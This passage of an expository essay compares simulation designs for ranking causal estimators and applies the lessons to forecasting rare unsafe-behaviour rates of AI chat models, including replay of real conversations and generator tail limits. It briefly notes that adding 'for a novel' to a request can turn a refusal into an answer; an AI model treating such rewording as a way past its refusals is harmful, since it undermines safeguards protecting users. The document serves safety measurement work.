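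Their main measure is average regret, the percentage by which the chosen estimator's error exceeds the best estimator's. They compare the two designs with a random pick and with a plain bootstrap, which resamples the records and measures how far each estimator's estimates fall from its estimate on the original sample. The table gives the regret in this test and two variants.

| Test | Aim | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap | Random pick |
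|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Least absolute bias | 3,067% | 3,766% | 1,000% | 1,184% |
| Trainees | Least mean squared error | 18% | 16% | 7.9% | 142% |
| Untrained controls | Least absolute bias | 30% | 42% | 10% | 19% |
| Untrained controls | Least mean squared error | 23% | 32% | 17% | 94% |
| No hidden differences | Least absolute bias | 594% | 670% | 972% | 522% |
| No hidden differences | Least mean squared error | 260% | 90% | 276% | 683% |

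The percentages for bias in the first test are so large partly because the best estimator's bias was only $16. In dollars, the placebo design's choice had about $490 more bias than the best estimator, and the structured design's choice had about $600 more. Both did worse than a random pick, which had about $190 more. The simulated order of the estimators also tended to run opposite to the true one. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged −0.21 for the placebo design and −0.37 for the structured design.

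Both designs did far better on mean squared error, because variance made up most of the error in this test and they reproduced the variances well. The bootstrap did better still, and it needs fewer design decisions. But it measures each estimator against that estimator's own answer, so it can't detect when a wrong model makes an estimator wrong on average. It probably did well here because that kind of error had little effect on the ranking.

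The experiment's $1,794 is an estimate and could be off by chance, so in the second test Advani and colleagues replaced the trainees with people from the experiment's control group. These people had no training, so the true effect is exactly zero. The best estimator had a bias of $954, and choosing an estimator with either design again gave more bias than picking one at random.

A bias of that size suggests that the controls differed from the CPS group in ways the records do not show. Neither design could have reproduced such a bias, because both generate data in which the recorded characteristics account for every systematic difference between the groups. The third test removes this disadvantage. Advani and colleagues filled in each person's missing outcome from the four most similar people in the other group, so that everyone had both outcomes. They then assigned treatment using only the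 propensity score and random noise.

Without hidden differences, the designs no longer ranked the estimators backwards on bias, but their rankings were about as good as chance (a tau of roughly zero for the placebo design and 0.06 for the structured one). Hidden differences can therefore explain only part of the earlier failure. On mean squared error, the bootstrap no longer did best. Advani and colleagues describe the two designs as marginally better than the bootstrap in this test, but that understates the structured design's advantage, since its regret was a third of the bootstrap's. All the procedures found the estimator with the lowest variance almost every time, yet the estimators they chose on mean squared error were still 90% to 276% worse than the best. The low-variance estimators were probably quite biased, and a bootstrap should struggle in that case.

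All three tests use records from one training programme, so the results could differ elsewhere. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to run several estimators and look at the range of answers instead of relying on a simulation to choose the best one. They think simulations are more useful for learning what makes each estimator fail, by varying settings such as the sample size or how unequal the variances are.

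### Resampling real characteristics

Many medical researchers use a compromise called plasmode simulation. They resample real people's characteristics and generate only the outcome from a formula, so they know the true effect without having to model how age, diagnoses and income are related. Alejandro Schuler and colleagues' procedure, which kept real characteristics and treatments, is an example.

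Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, reviewed plasmode simulation and found that it leaves the investigator more choices than its reputation for realism suggests. The investigator still picks the formula for the outcome, which gives an advantage to the statistical method closest to that formula. The investigator also picks how many records to draw each time. Four research groups working from the same dataset of 49,653 records drew 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000. Schreck and colleagues found no explicit justification for the number in any study they reviewed. A plasmode simulation is also limited to the kinds of people in the sample, whereas a researcher who specifies the whole process by hand can include extreme and rare cases.

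Whether real characteristics improve a simulation depends on how wrong the researcher's assumptions would otherwise be. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, tested this for the mean squared error of ordinary linear regression. They set up a true process, computed the regression's true error, and compared two ways of estimating it. In a parametric simulation, the researcher assumes a distribution for the characteristics, while in a plasmode simulation, the researcher resamples characteristics drawn from the true process. The parametric simulation estimated the error more accurately when its assumptions were correct.

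A moderate error in the researcher's assumptions was enough to reverse the result. With two characteristics whose true correlation was 0.2, and samples of 100 people, plasmode simulation became the better method once the researcher assumed a correlation of 0.29 or more. That threshold applies to drawing 100 people without repeats from a dataset of 1,000. If the researcher had only 100 real records and used the ordinary bootstrap, the threshold rose to 0.39.

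The resampling method mattered much more with 50 characteristics, where the threshold was 0.24 for drawing without repeats from the larger dataset and 0.78 for the ordinary bootstrap. Even with every other assumption correct, the ordinary bootstrap's estimate of the regression's error was off by about 2.5 times the true value. A bootstrap sample of 100 records contains about 63 different people on average, which leaves very little information for estimating 51 coefficients. Stolte and colleagues suggest that researchers with no larger dataset to draw from keep the real records as they are, or nearly so, and regenerate only the outcomes.

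They also tried correlations taken from real datasets. In data on wine quality, for example, no single assumed correlation came close to fitting all the pairs of variables, and many of the plasmode variants beat every simplified parametric simulation. This is good evidence for using real characteristics when their relationships are irregular. But the evidence concerns the error of one simple estimator, and a simulation can get one estimator's error roughly right and still rank several estimators wrongly.

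Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies*, found such a distortion in a popular version of the method, which resamples each person's characteristics and treatment together. Every copy of a person then has the same treatment, the flaw for which Athey and colleagues rejected the bootstrap. Chance differences between treated and untreated people in the original data also recur in every artificial dataset, whereas they would average out over new studies. An estimator that relies on the propensity score therefore looks biased even if its model is correct.

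A larger dataset does not solve the problem, because this false bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error. The bias was especially large for rare outcomes. In a simulation with 10,000 people, 5% of whom had the outcome, a weighting estimator with a correct model appeared to have a bias of 9.4%, or 0.75 standard errors. When Shaw and colleagues resampled only the characteristics and generated the treatment from a propensity model, the bias fell to 0.05%, or 0.004 standard errors. A regression with the correct outcome model did equally well either way. A researcher who resampled the treatment would therefore have wrongly concluded that regression was much less biased than weighting.

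The gap was smaller in a simulation based on the health records of about 50,000 people starting treatment for depression. The weighting estimator's apparent bias was 0.20 standard errors with resampled treatment and 0.04 with generated treatment, and its confidence intervals were accurate either way. Shaw and colleagues recommend generating the treatment in all cases. This requires the researcher to model the treatment too, so in this case the simulation with less modelling gave the less fair comparison.

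### Neural generators and the effects their users set

Advani and colleagues tested no neural generator, so their percentages cannot be applied to one. Their argument about biases and variances still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the artificial data are generated. A neural generator is more likely to meet the argument's conditions, because it can learn that trainees' earnings vary more than other people's, or that training helps some people more than others, without anyone writing this into a formula.

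The generator may also learn these things imperfectly. In one of Athey and colleagues' fits, the generated trainees' earnings had only about half the variance of real trainees' earnings. In the worked example above, cutting the variance ratio from 6 to 3 makes regression look better than weighting when weighting is actually better. Even a very flexible generator cannot learn hidden differences between trainees and comparison people, because the records hold no information about them. The Wasserstein generator, like the placebo and structured designs, assumes there are none.

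Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, respond to this limitation with a generator called Credence, whose user decides how large the hidden differences are. Credence uses variational autoencoders, pairs of neural networks in which one network compresses each record into a few noisy numbers and the other reconstructs the record from them. After training, the second network can turn random noise into new records. The user supplies two functions:

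$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

$$g(x,z)=\mathbb{E}[Y(z)\mid X=x,Z=z]-\mathbb{E}[Y(z)\mid X=x,Z=1-z]$$

The function $f$ is the effect of treatment on people with characteristics $x$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment. The function $g$ is the hidden confounding, with $Z$ equal to 1 for people who took the treatment and 0 for the rest. If trainees would have earned $500 more than similar people in the comparison group even without the course, then $g(x,0)$ is −$500, because $g$ is the comparison group's average minus the trainees'. Training the generator makes its records resemble the real ones and penalises departures from $f$ and $g$, with the strength of these penalties set by two further numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

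Parikh and colleagues compared Credence's rankings with those of an oracle, someone who knows the true process and can draw fresh samples from it. They used two artificial processes with ten characteristics and 2,500 people per sample, and fitted Credence to a single sample from each. In the first process, a method based on boosted decision trees was the most biased in both rankings, whether the user gave Credence the true effect or set the effect to zero. In the second, propensity-score matching was badly biased in both rankings, and the same few flexible methods were the least biased. When the user added strong hidden confounding to the first process, which had none, almost every method looked biased.

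Parikh and colleagues conclude that Credence reproduces the oracle's rankings when the user's settings "broadly align" with the true process. This is encouraging, especially because assuming an effect of zero was close enough in both cases. But a researcher with real data does not know whether the settings align. The comparison also used one fitted sample from each of two processes, whereas Advani and colleagues repeated theirs on 1,000 samples. One fit can't show how often Credence would pick the wrong method on other samples from the same process.

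Two tests on real data are harder to interpret. Parikh and colleagues fitted Credence to data on job trainees and the PSID comparison group, and to non-experimental records from Project STAR, a Tennessee study of class sizes. Both times, they set the effect and the hidden confounding to zero and used the study's randomised experiment as the benchmark. On the job-training data, Credence ranked the methods by bias in largely the same order as the experiment did, but the methods' biases against the experiment were all similar, so there was little ranking to reproduce. Credence did not match how much the estimates varied.

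On the class-size data, most methods had almost no bias in Credence's simulation, yet their estimates from the real records differed significantly from the experiment's. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the experiment's result may not apply to the comparison schools. Hidden differences between the pupils could also explain the gap. Even if those differences were large, the methods would look nearly unbiased in a simulation with hidden confounding set to zero.

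Credence's penalties do not guarantee that the generated data have the effect the user asked for. de Vassimon Manela, Battaglia and Evans (2024), in *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference*, object that users have to check the effect afterwards, and that a stricter penalty can make the data less realistic. Their own generator, Frugal Flows, makes the average effect exact by giving it a separate part of the model:

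$$p(x,y\mid do(t))=p(y\mid do(t))\times c(x,y\mid t)\times\prod_i p(x_i)$$

The factor $p(y\mid do(t))$ is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received treatment $t$, whatever their characteristics. The other factors describe each characteristic separately, except for $c$, which describes how the characteristics and the outcome depend on one another. Frugal Flows learns the factors with normalising flows, networks that turn simple noise into realistic data through reversible steps. Because the factors are separate, the user can replace the outcome distribution with one that has an average effect of exactly $1,000 and leave the rest as fitted. The user can also imitate hidden confounding by linking who gets the treatment to the outcome in a way that the recorded characteristics don't explain.

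de Vassimon Manela and colleagues fitted the generator to the randomised job-training data and to records on American retirement accounts, set the effect to $1,000 and ran ten methods on 50 generated datasets for each setting. The methods were unbiased when treatment was random. With the confounding learned from the retirement data, the simple difference in means was badly off and most other methods were right, and with hidden confounding added every method was biased. The generator therefore behaves as intended. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues did not compare its rankings with an oracle's, and an exact effect does not make a ranking correct. The biases and variances of the methods also depend on everything the generator had to learn from the data. Fitting it takes extensive tuning, and it learns effects more accurately from large datasets.

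Letting researchers set the effect also gives them back a choice that fitting a generator to data was supposed to remove. Even setting the effect to zero for everyone is not neutral, because it rules out effects that vary between people, and that variation biased the regression in Advani and colleagues' second example. A researcher who wanted linear regression to do well could choose a constant effect and no hidden confounding.

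Parikh and colleagues recommend trying a range of settings. They suggest choosing the hidden confounding by leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn and taking the largest resulting bias, while letting the generator find the effect itself. They also suggest defining a class of possible functions, such as polynomials up to the third degree, searching it for the most damaging effect and confounding, and choosing the method that performs best under them. This worst-case search prevents the researcher from reporting only one convenient setting, but the researcher still defines the class. Credence also needs careful tuning for each dataset, and Parikh and colleagues leave an automatic procedure "requiring minimal discretion from the applied researcher" to future work.

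## What carries over to safety evaluation, and why rare failures are harder

A Monte Carlo study of causal effects needs artificial outcomes as well as artificial people. Safety evaluators only have to imitate deployment traffic, because they can run the model under test on any input and grade its response. A poor generator would give them the wrong mix of inputs, but it would not change $q(x)$, the model's probability of failing on input $x$.

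### How the two problems differ

An evaluator can give the same conversation to two models and grade both responses, whereas economists cannot observe what one person would have earned under both conditions. This removes the propensity-score objection that led Athey and colleagues to reject resampling, because the evaluator decides which model responds and so a conversation has no fixed treatment. Since a model may respond differently each time, replaying a prefix several times can improve the estimate of $q$ for that prefix, but it adds no information about the rest of the traffic.

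Safety evaluation is harder in other ways. Economists compute the true effect from their artificial population, while evaluators have only a grader's labels. Small grading errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 adds 10 false failures per 100,000 responses, more than twice GPT-5.4's whole post-release rate for extremism.

Evaluators also often need to know the failure rate itself, while economists need only to rank estimators. A simulation that made every estimator's error 30% too small would still rank them correctly. Errors may also cancel when an evaluator only wants to know which of two models is safer, but they won't if the generator produces too few of the inputs on which one model does much worse than the other. A developer deciding whether a failure rate is tolerable needs an accurate estimate of that rate. If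 the test inputs trigger only 30% of the failures, the developer will measure 3 failures per 100,000 when the true rate is 10.

### The remaining case for a generator

Without the propensity-score problem, a generator needs some other advantage over replay, and privacy may be one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that developers usually cannot share real conversations with outside evaluators, who therefore lack the most informative evidence about how models behave. Athey and colleagues note that a modified GAN can satisfy formal privacy guarantees, which would let researchers benefit from confidential records without seeing them. A developer could in principle release generated conversations in the same way.

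Such privacy guarantees usually limit how much any one person's records can change the trained generator. That protects users, but it also makes it hard for the generator to reproduce a situation that only one or two users were in, so a stronger guarantee tends to mean worse coverage of very rare failures. Outside evaluators can also work without a generator by replaying conversations from the public WildChat collection, as Sheahan and Carroll do. Those conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so generated ones would be useful if they were closer to current use.

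The other candidate is new inputs. Replay covers only what users have already typed, and only in products whose data the developer can process. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. A fitted generator would not fill these gaps by itself, because it also needs source data from this traffic. It could recombine what the source data contain, for example by putting a medical question in the middle of a long coding session, but we cannot use the source data to test the assumption that real users will do the same.

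### Four predictions

The econometric studies suggest four things about test sets drawn from fitted generators. All four are inferences, because the studies did not test language models.

Fitting a generator should replace the designer's choices about inputs with choices about which weeks and products to draw data from, which generator and settings to use, and how to instruct the grader. Athey and colleagues similarly replaced choices about earnings with choices about the network and its training. The evaluation designer would make fewer choices than the thousands that go into writing prompts by hand, and could more easily fix them before seeing any results.

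A test is likely to give wrong results about any behaviour that depends on a feature the generator omits, however many inputs the designer generates. Advani and colleagues' placebo design, which left out a difference in variance, picked the worse estimator almost every time. Similarly, a test whose generator writes only opening messages would miss a failure that appears after twenty turns. An evaluator can therefore list what the generator leaves out, such as attachments or tool outputs, and expect errors in the behaviours that depend on them.

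Replay should estimate the unsafe-behaviour rate at least as well as a generator fitted to the same conversations, because the generator's information about the traffic comes mainly from those conversations and the generator adds errors of its own. Artificial users also would not fix replay's main weakness, which is that the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to such differences. Replay could do worse than a generator when source data are scarce. Stolte and colleagues found that a simulation built on correct assumptions beat one that resampled real characteristics, and a language model already trained on a lot of human writing might likewise improve on a few hundred real conversations.

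No estimator performed best in all three job-training samples, even though the same 185 trainees appeared in each. This suggests that results from one data source will not carry over to another. Sheahan and Carroll's evidence only partly supports this prediction. Replaying WildChat conversations predicted rates in OpenAI's own traffic to within a factor of about three on average, closer than the econometric results would suggest. But for the six behaviours most connected to agentic work, where the model carries out tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's conversations are short and contain little such work.

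We can learn little about rare events from these predictions, because the econometric studies estimate averages. In the CPS sample of 16,177 people, a 0.02% slice is three people. A generator could leave out all three and barely change the average effect of training. Shaw and colleagues did study rare outcomes, but theirs affected 5% of people, or 5,000 per 100,000, which is nearly 80 times GPT-5.4's post-release rate for harassment. Simple arithmetic is a better way to work out how well a generator must fit to give a rare rate correctly.

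### What a close fit guarantees

Write $G(x)$ for the probability that the generator produces the input $x$, and $r_G$ for the unsafe-behaviour rate on generated inputs. The error in the rate is

$$r_G-r=\sum_x \big(G(x)-D(x)\big)\,q(x)$$

Since $q$ is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The measured rate falls furthest below the truth if the model always fails on the inputs that the generator produces too seldom and never fails on the others. The test then misses exactly the probability that the generator has taken away from those inputs. This amount is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs $A$:

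$$|r_G-r|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(D,G)=\max_A|D(A)-G(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|D(x)-G(x)|$$

The same limit holds for overestimates. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) uses total variation to analyse generators because this distance controls the worst-case error in the average of any bounded quantity.

A distance of 0.01 means that no topic, style or other category of input has a share that is off by more than one percentage point, but it still allows an error of 0.01 in the rate, or 1,000 per 100,000. The highest post-release rate among the GPT-5.4 behaviours in the first section's table was 110 per 100,000, so a generator this close could still make all of them look absent. To guarantee an error below 5 per 100,000, the distance would have to be below 0.00005.

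Generators are unlikely to come near that figure. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained five generators on about 15,700 small photographs in 100 classes and compared how often each class appeared in the real and the generated pictures. The closest generator had a distance of 0.56 on class frequencies alone, and the distance between the full distributions of pictures is at least as large. These generators were small and had little data, so a large language model fitted to millions of conversations may do far better, but the distance would have to shrink by a factor of about ten thousand.

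The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the first section's example, charged chats make up 1% of the traffic and the model fails on 0.2% of them. A generator that halves their share has a distance of 0.005, so the bound allows an error of 500 per 100,000, but the measured rate falls only from about 7 to about 6 per 100,000. The drop is small because the model seldom fails even on charged chats. If an evaluator knew that $q$ never exceeds 1% on any input, the permitted error at a distance of 0.01 would shrink from 1,000 to 10 per 100,000. But the inputs on which $q$ does exceed 1% may well be ones that nobody has tried.

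### Losing a small slice of traffic

Suppose 0.02% of conversations share some unusual situation in which the model fails half the time. These failures make up 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 of all responses, or 10 per 100,000. Now suppose a generator reproduces the rest of the traffic perfectly but never produces this situation. The test then misses all 10 failures. If the model otherwise fails 7 times per 100,000 responses, the measured rate is 7 per 100,000 instead of the true 17.

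A realism check would almost certainly pass this generator. Imagine a perfect judge who knows both distributions and sees one input at a time, with equal chances that it is real or generated. The judge can be sure only when an input comes from the missing slice, which happens for 0.02% of the real inputs. On everything else the judge can do essentially no better than guess. The best possible accuracy is

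$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(D,G)\big)=\tfrac12(1+0.0002)=50.01\%$$

Measuring accuracy precisely enough to notice this would take more than 25 million judgements, because even with that many, the standard error would be 0.01 percentage points, as large as the judge's advantage over a coin flip.

The omission is much easier to detect for someone who knows what to look for. A sample of about 15,000 real conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one from the slice, while a search of the generated set would find none. A designer who knows about a slice can also deliberately oversample it and correct for this with weights. Both methods require knowing about the slice, so the difficulty remains for slices that nobody has thought of.

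Training does little to make the generator reproduce such a slice accurately. Developers usually train a language model to lower the average negative log probability it assigns to real text. Leaving the slice out altogether would raise this average enormously, because some real text would have zero probability. But producing the slice half as often as it occurs raises the average by only about 0.00004 per conversation if the other inputs take up the freed probability, while an ordinary sentence contributes something like 30. A developer watching the training curve would never see the difference, yet half of the slice's failures would be missing from the test.

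### When a small change of wording matters

The Wasserstein distance, which Athey and colleagues used to train their generator, also bounds the error in the rate, but only in combination with a second number:

$$|r_G-r|\;\le\;L\cdot W(D,G)$$

Here $L$ is the largest amount by which $q$ changes per unit of distance between two inputs. If $q$ changes slowly, a generated input slightly different from a real one has almost the same risk, and a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small error. This is often true of earnings data, since a person who earned $13,000 last year has much the same prospects as one who earned $13,100.

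A small change to a prompt can sharply change a language model's response. Adding "for a novel" to a request, for example, may turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose distance is the number of words changed, and changing one word can raise the failure probability by as much as 0.5. Then $L$, the most the failure probability can change per word, is 0.5. Even if matching the generated conversations to the deployment data took only one word change per hundred conversations, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the estimated failure rate could be off by 0.005, or 500 failures per 100,000 conversations.

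Omitting the slice also barely changes this distance. If each conversation in the slice differs from some ordinary one by ten words, omitting them all adds only 0.0002 × 10 = 0.002 words to the distance. Measuring distance between embeddings (the lists of numbers that models use to represent text) instead of counting words would not solve the problem, because two wordings can have nearly the same embedding and still lead to different responses.

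### Why generators miss extreme values

For numerical data there is a theorem about what common generators cannot produce. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, call the distribution of a quantity $Z$ heavy-tailed if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big]=\infty\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with insurance claims or daily changes in share prices. A bell curve is light-tailed. Jaini and colleagues proved that a Lipschitz function, one whose slope never exceeds some limit $L$, turns light-tailed noise into light-tailed output. Most neural networks are Lipschitz because they consist of linear steps and simple nonlinear functions with limited slopes.

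The reason is easy to see when the noise is a single number. A function with slope at most $L$ satisfies $|g(z)|\le|g(0)|+L|z|$, so

$$P\big(|g(Z)|>t\big)\;\le\;P\!\left(|Z|>\frac{t-|g(0)|}{L}\right)$$

An extreme output therefore requires extreme noise. If $g(0)=0$ and $L=10$, an output beyond 60 needs noise beyond 6, which a standard bell curve produces about twice in a billion draws. A standard Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, produces a value beyond 60 about once in 94 draws.

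More noise variables do not help. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, apply a classical result which in its usual form reads

$$P\big(|g(Z)-\mathbb{E}\,g(Z)|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}$$

and holds for any number of independent bell-curve inputs. (Their paper prints a tighter bound, which a single standard bell-curve variable already violates.) Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extend the conclusion to variational autoencoders and to diffusion models, which turn noise into data through many small steps. They stress that neither more training data nor a larger network removes the limitation, and that typical samples can still look right because the theorem does not restrict the centre of the distribution.

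Their experiments show both effects. They trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a two-variable Cauchy distribution. The generated samples matched the distribution's centre well but contained no outlying values. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. Jaini and colleagues trained a normalising flow that also failed to reproduce the heavy tails of its data. On a scale where higher numbers mean heavier tails, the data had a value of 0.81, while the flow's input noise and its output after training both had a value of 0.15.

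The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds when $L$ is very large. In Tam and Dunson's result for diffusion models, the limits for the separate steps multiply, so a thousand steps with a slope limit of 1.01 each have a combined limit of about 21,000. That would rule out very little at the sizes that occur in practice. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem alone.

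### Remedies for numerical tails

In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) change the noise fed to the generator. They first show that the tail of a generator's output depends closely on its design. With noise between 0 and 1, the output has a hard limit, and a GAN of this kind trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions never produced a value beyond ±15. With bell-curve noise, the output has bell-curve tails, because the common types of network they study are made of finitely many straight pieces and only stretch and shift the noise once it is far enough from the centre. They conclude that such generators interpolate well between training records but do not extrapolate sensibly beyond them.

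Their own generator draws its noise from a generalized Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed:

$$Z_\xi=\frac{U^{-\xi}-1}{\xi}$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\xi$, the tail index, sets how heavy the tail is. With $\xi=1$, a draw of $U=0.001$ gives 999. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the same draw gives only 6.9. The researcher estimates $\xi$ from the largest values in the data or sets it from prior belief. Training needs a change as well, because the Wasserstein distance can be infinite between very heavy-tailed distributions. Huster and colleagues replace the distance $|x-y|$ with $|x-y|^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is larger than $\xi$, which keeps it finite.

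This remedy depends on the researcher's assumption about the tail. The data contain few extreme values, so they provide little evidence of whether the chosen $\xi$ holds beyond the largest of them, and the assumption determines how often the generator produces something worse than anyone has recorded. A designer could make disasters common or rare by moving $\xi$ within the range that the data allow. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) adds the complication that if the noise is equally heavy-tailed in every direction, so is the output, and variables with different tails therefore need different noise.

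Recent work applies similar ideas to flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that gradually carries noise towards data. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, leaves the noise alone and compresses the data before training:

$$\phi(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\log(1+|x|)$$

This turns 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. The network learns the compressed values, and reversing the formula afterwards spreads its output again. The reversal is not Lipschitz, so the theorem does not apply to the whole procedure. On a benchmark with 144 settings and up to 100 variables, the method beat specialised alternatives on measures of the tail and was the only one with no severe failures in 2,880 runs.

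But the theorem still applies to the compressed values. Compression turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, which is heavier than a bell curve's, so a Lipschitz network fed bell-curve noise cannot match it exactly. The most extreme values should remain too rare after the compression is reversed, as Huster and colleagues found when they used the same trick in a GAN. Pachebat's results suggest that this shortfall matters little over the range the benchmark covers.

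Two other proposals change the starting point. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) allows noise with heavier tails than a bell curve, and *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) uses a better starting distribution for a diffusion model. The second paper does not establish when a network can learn the later steps accurately from heavy-tailed data.

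Cherkaoui and colleagues doubt that matching the noise to the data is generally worth it. Their theory suggests that heavy-tailed noise gives a better starting point but makes the remaining steps harder to learn. In their experiments, models with bell-curve noise often did as well or better. They also note that better training cannot make up for missing observations from the tail.

One of their tests is especially relevant to safety evaluation because it concerns rare categories rather than extreme values. The most common class in the photograph dataset had ten times as many pictures as the rarest. A standard diffusion model reproduced 56.3% of the rare classes' share, while two models designed for heavy tails reproduced only 11.3% and 5.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain, but the results show that a generator built to produce extreme values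 isn't necessarily good at producing rare categories.

### What a tail means for text

Conversations have a few numerical tails, such as their length or the number of times a model uses a tool. Most rare inputs, though, are about an unusual topic or situation and have no numerical size. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a small fraction of facts occur very often in text from the web, while most appear rarely. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) similarly argue in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* that unusual sentences are individually improbable but together make up a large part of what people say.

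The Lipschitz theorem does not cover ordinary language models, because they do not transform noise into a number. At each step they compute a probability for every word or word fragment in their vocabulary and draw one according to those probabilities. None of the probabilities is exactly zero, so the models can in principle produce any text, but whether they produce unusual text often enough is an empirical question.

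LeBrun and colleagues used a method much like a Monte Carlo study to test how well language models estimate the probability of rare sentences. They trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the probabilities. The new models gave unseen sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer. Training on more sentences, up to 30 million, reduced the shortfall at first, but the improvement levelled off. The models had assigned the missing probability to garbled text that the artificial language would almost never produce.

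Part of this result was unavoidable, because any imperfect model will on average assign too low a log-probability to text from the true language. The finding that the shortfall grows with rarity is more informative, but it doesn't show that generated text leaves out whole situations. For example, a generator could assign too low a probability to every real sentence about a custody dispute and still write about custody disputes as often as real users do, using other sentences. The models were also small by present standards.

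In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) found a clearer loss in continuous diffusion language models, a newer kind of generator that refines a whole passage at once as a set of numbers and turns it into words only at the end. They generated 1,000 passages with the largest version of one such model, ELF, and compared their words with those in human text of the kind ELF was trained on. They grouped words by Zipf frequency, a logarithmic scale on which each step down means a word is ten times rarer.

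| Zipf frequency | Share of words, human | Share of words, ELF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 46.20% | 48.13% | 1.04 |
| 4 to 5 | 21.27% | 22.64% | 1.06 |
| 3 to 4 | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| Below 2 | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not a word | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

Common words appear about as often as they should, but the rarest appear less than a third as often as they should. A version with a sixth of the parameters had almost the same shortfall for the rarest words. Yang and Pan attribute the shortfall to averaging. When a rare word and a common one both fit, the model moves towards a point between them, and the nearest word to that point is usually the common one. The mechanism differs from the one in the Lipschitz theorem, but the effect is similar in that typical cases are realistic and rare ones are underrepresented. Standard quality measures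 did not detect the problem. Perplexity, which scores how predictable a text is to another model, can even improve when a generator avoids rare words.

GPT-2, an older model that draws one word at a time, did not have this limitation. The same trained model produced anything from almost no rare words to 1.27 times the human share, depending only on the rule for picking each word from the computed probabilities. A language model can therefore produce enough rare words, but the test designer controls the setting that determines how many, so two designers with the same source data and generator could get very different tails. Yang and Pan's remedy fixes some rare words in advance and generates the passage around them. It brought the share to between 0.82 and 1.10 times the human level, but it also has a setting for how many words to fix.

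A designer could tune either setting until the word counts match real traffic, but the situations might still differ. For example, a user might mention a custody dispute early in a conversation and ask about sleeping pills much later. That conversation may use only common words, but the combination could still be very rare.

The tested model may also do badly in these same situations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that models often respond to questions about rare topics with fluent but false statements. If the generator is also a language model that learned from similar text, it may write too little about the topics on which the tested model makes false statements. The generator's errors would then coincide with the tested model's failures, and the error in the measured rate would be closer to the worst case than in the charged-chats example.

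## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

Replay uses only inputs that real users wrote, so no generator can leave out the situations in which a model fails. It is therefore the closest counterpart in safety evaluation to the econometricians' bootstrap. Developers can also run a check that econometricians rarely can, by comparing the forecast rate of unsafe behaviour with the rate measured in real traffic after release. Williams and colleagues did this for three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

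### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps. First, the evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation only up to and including the picked message. Second, the new model writes the next response to each of these prefixes, in a setting that imitates the real product as closely as possible. Third, an automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the evaluator adds any new kinds to the list of tracked behaviours. Fourth, the evaluator finalises the graders' instructions for each behaviour and calculates the share of responses that the graders flag, which is the forecast. If the developer releases the model, the fifth step is to run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

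Williams and colleagues write $X\to Y$ for responses by model $X$ to prefixes from model $Y$'s deployment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is $r(5.4\to5.2)$, the rate of flagged responses when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They hope to predict the rate $r(5.4)$, which they can measure only after release.

The new model writes only one response per prefix, so replay cannot show how users would react or what would happen later in the conversation. Continuing the conversation would require someone or something to write the user's next message, and replay would then depend partly on a generator. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is weak evidence that generated users are unnecessary, at least for behaviours that a grader can recognise in a single response.

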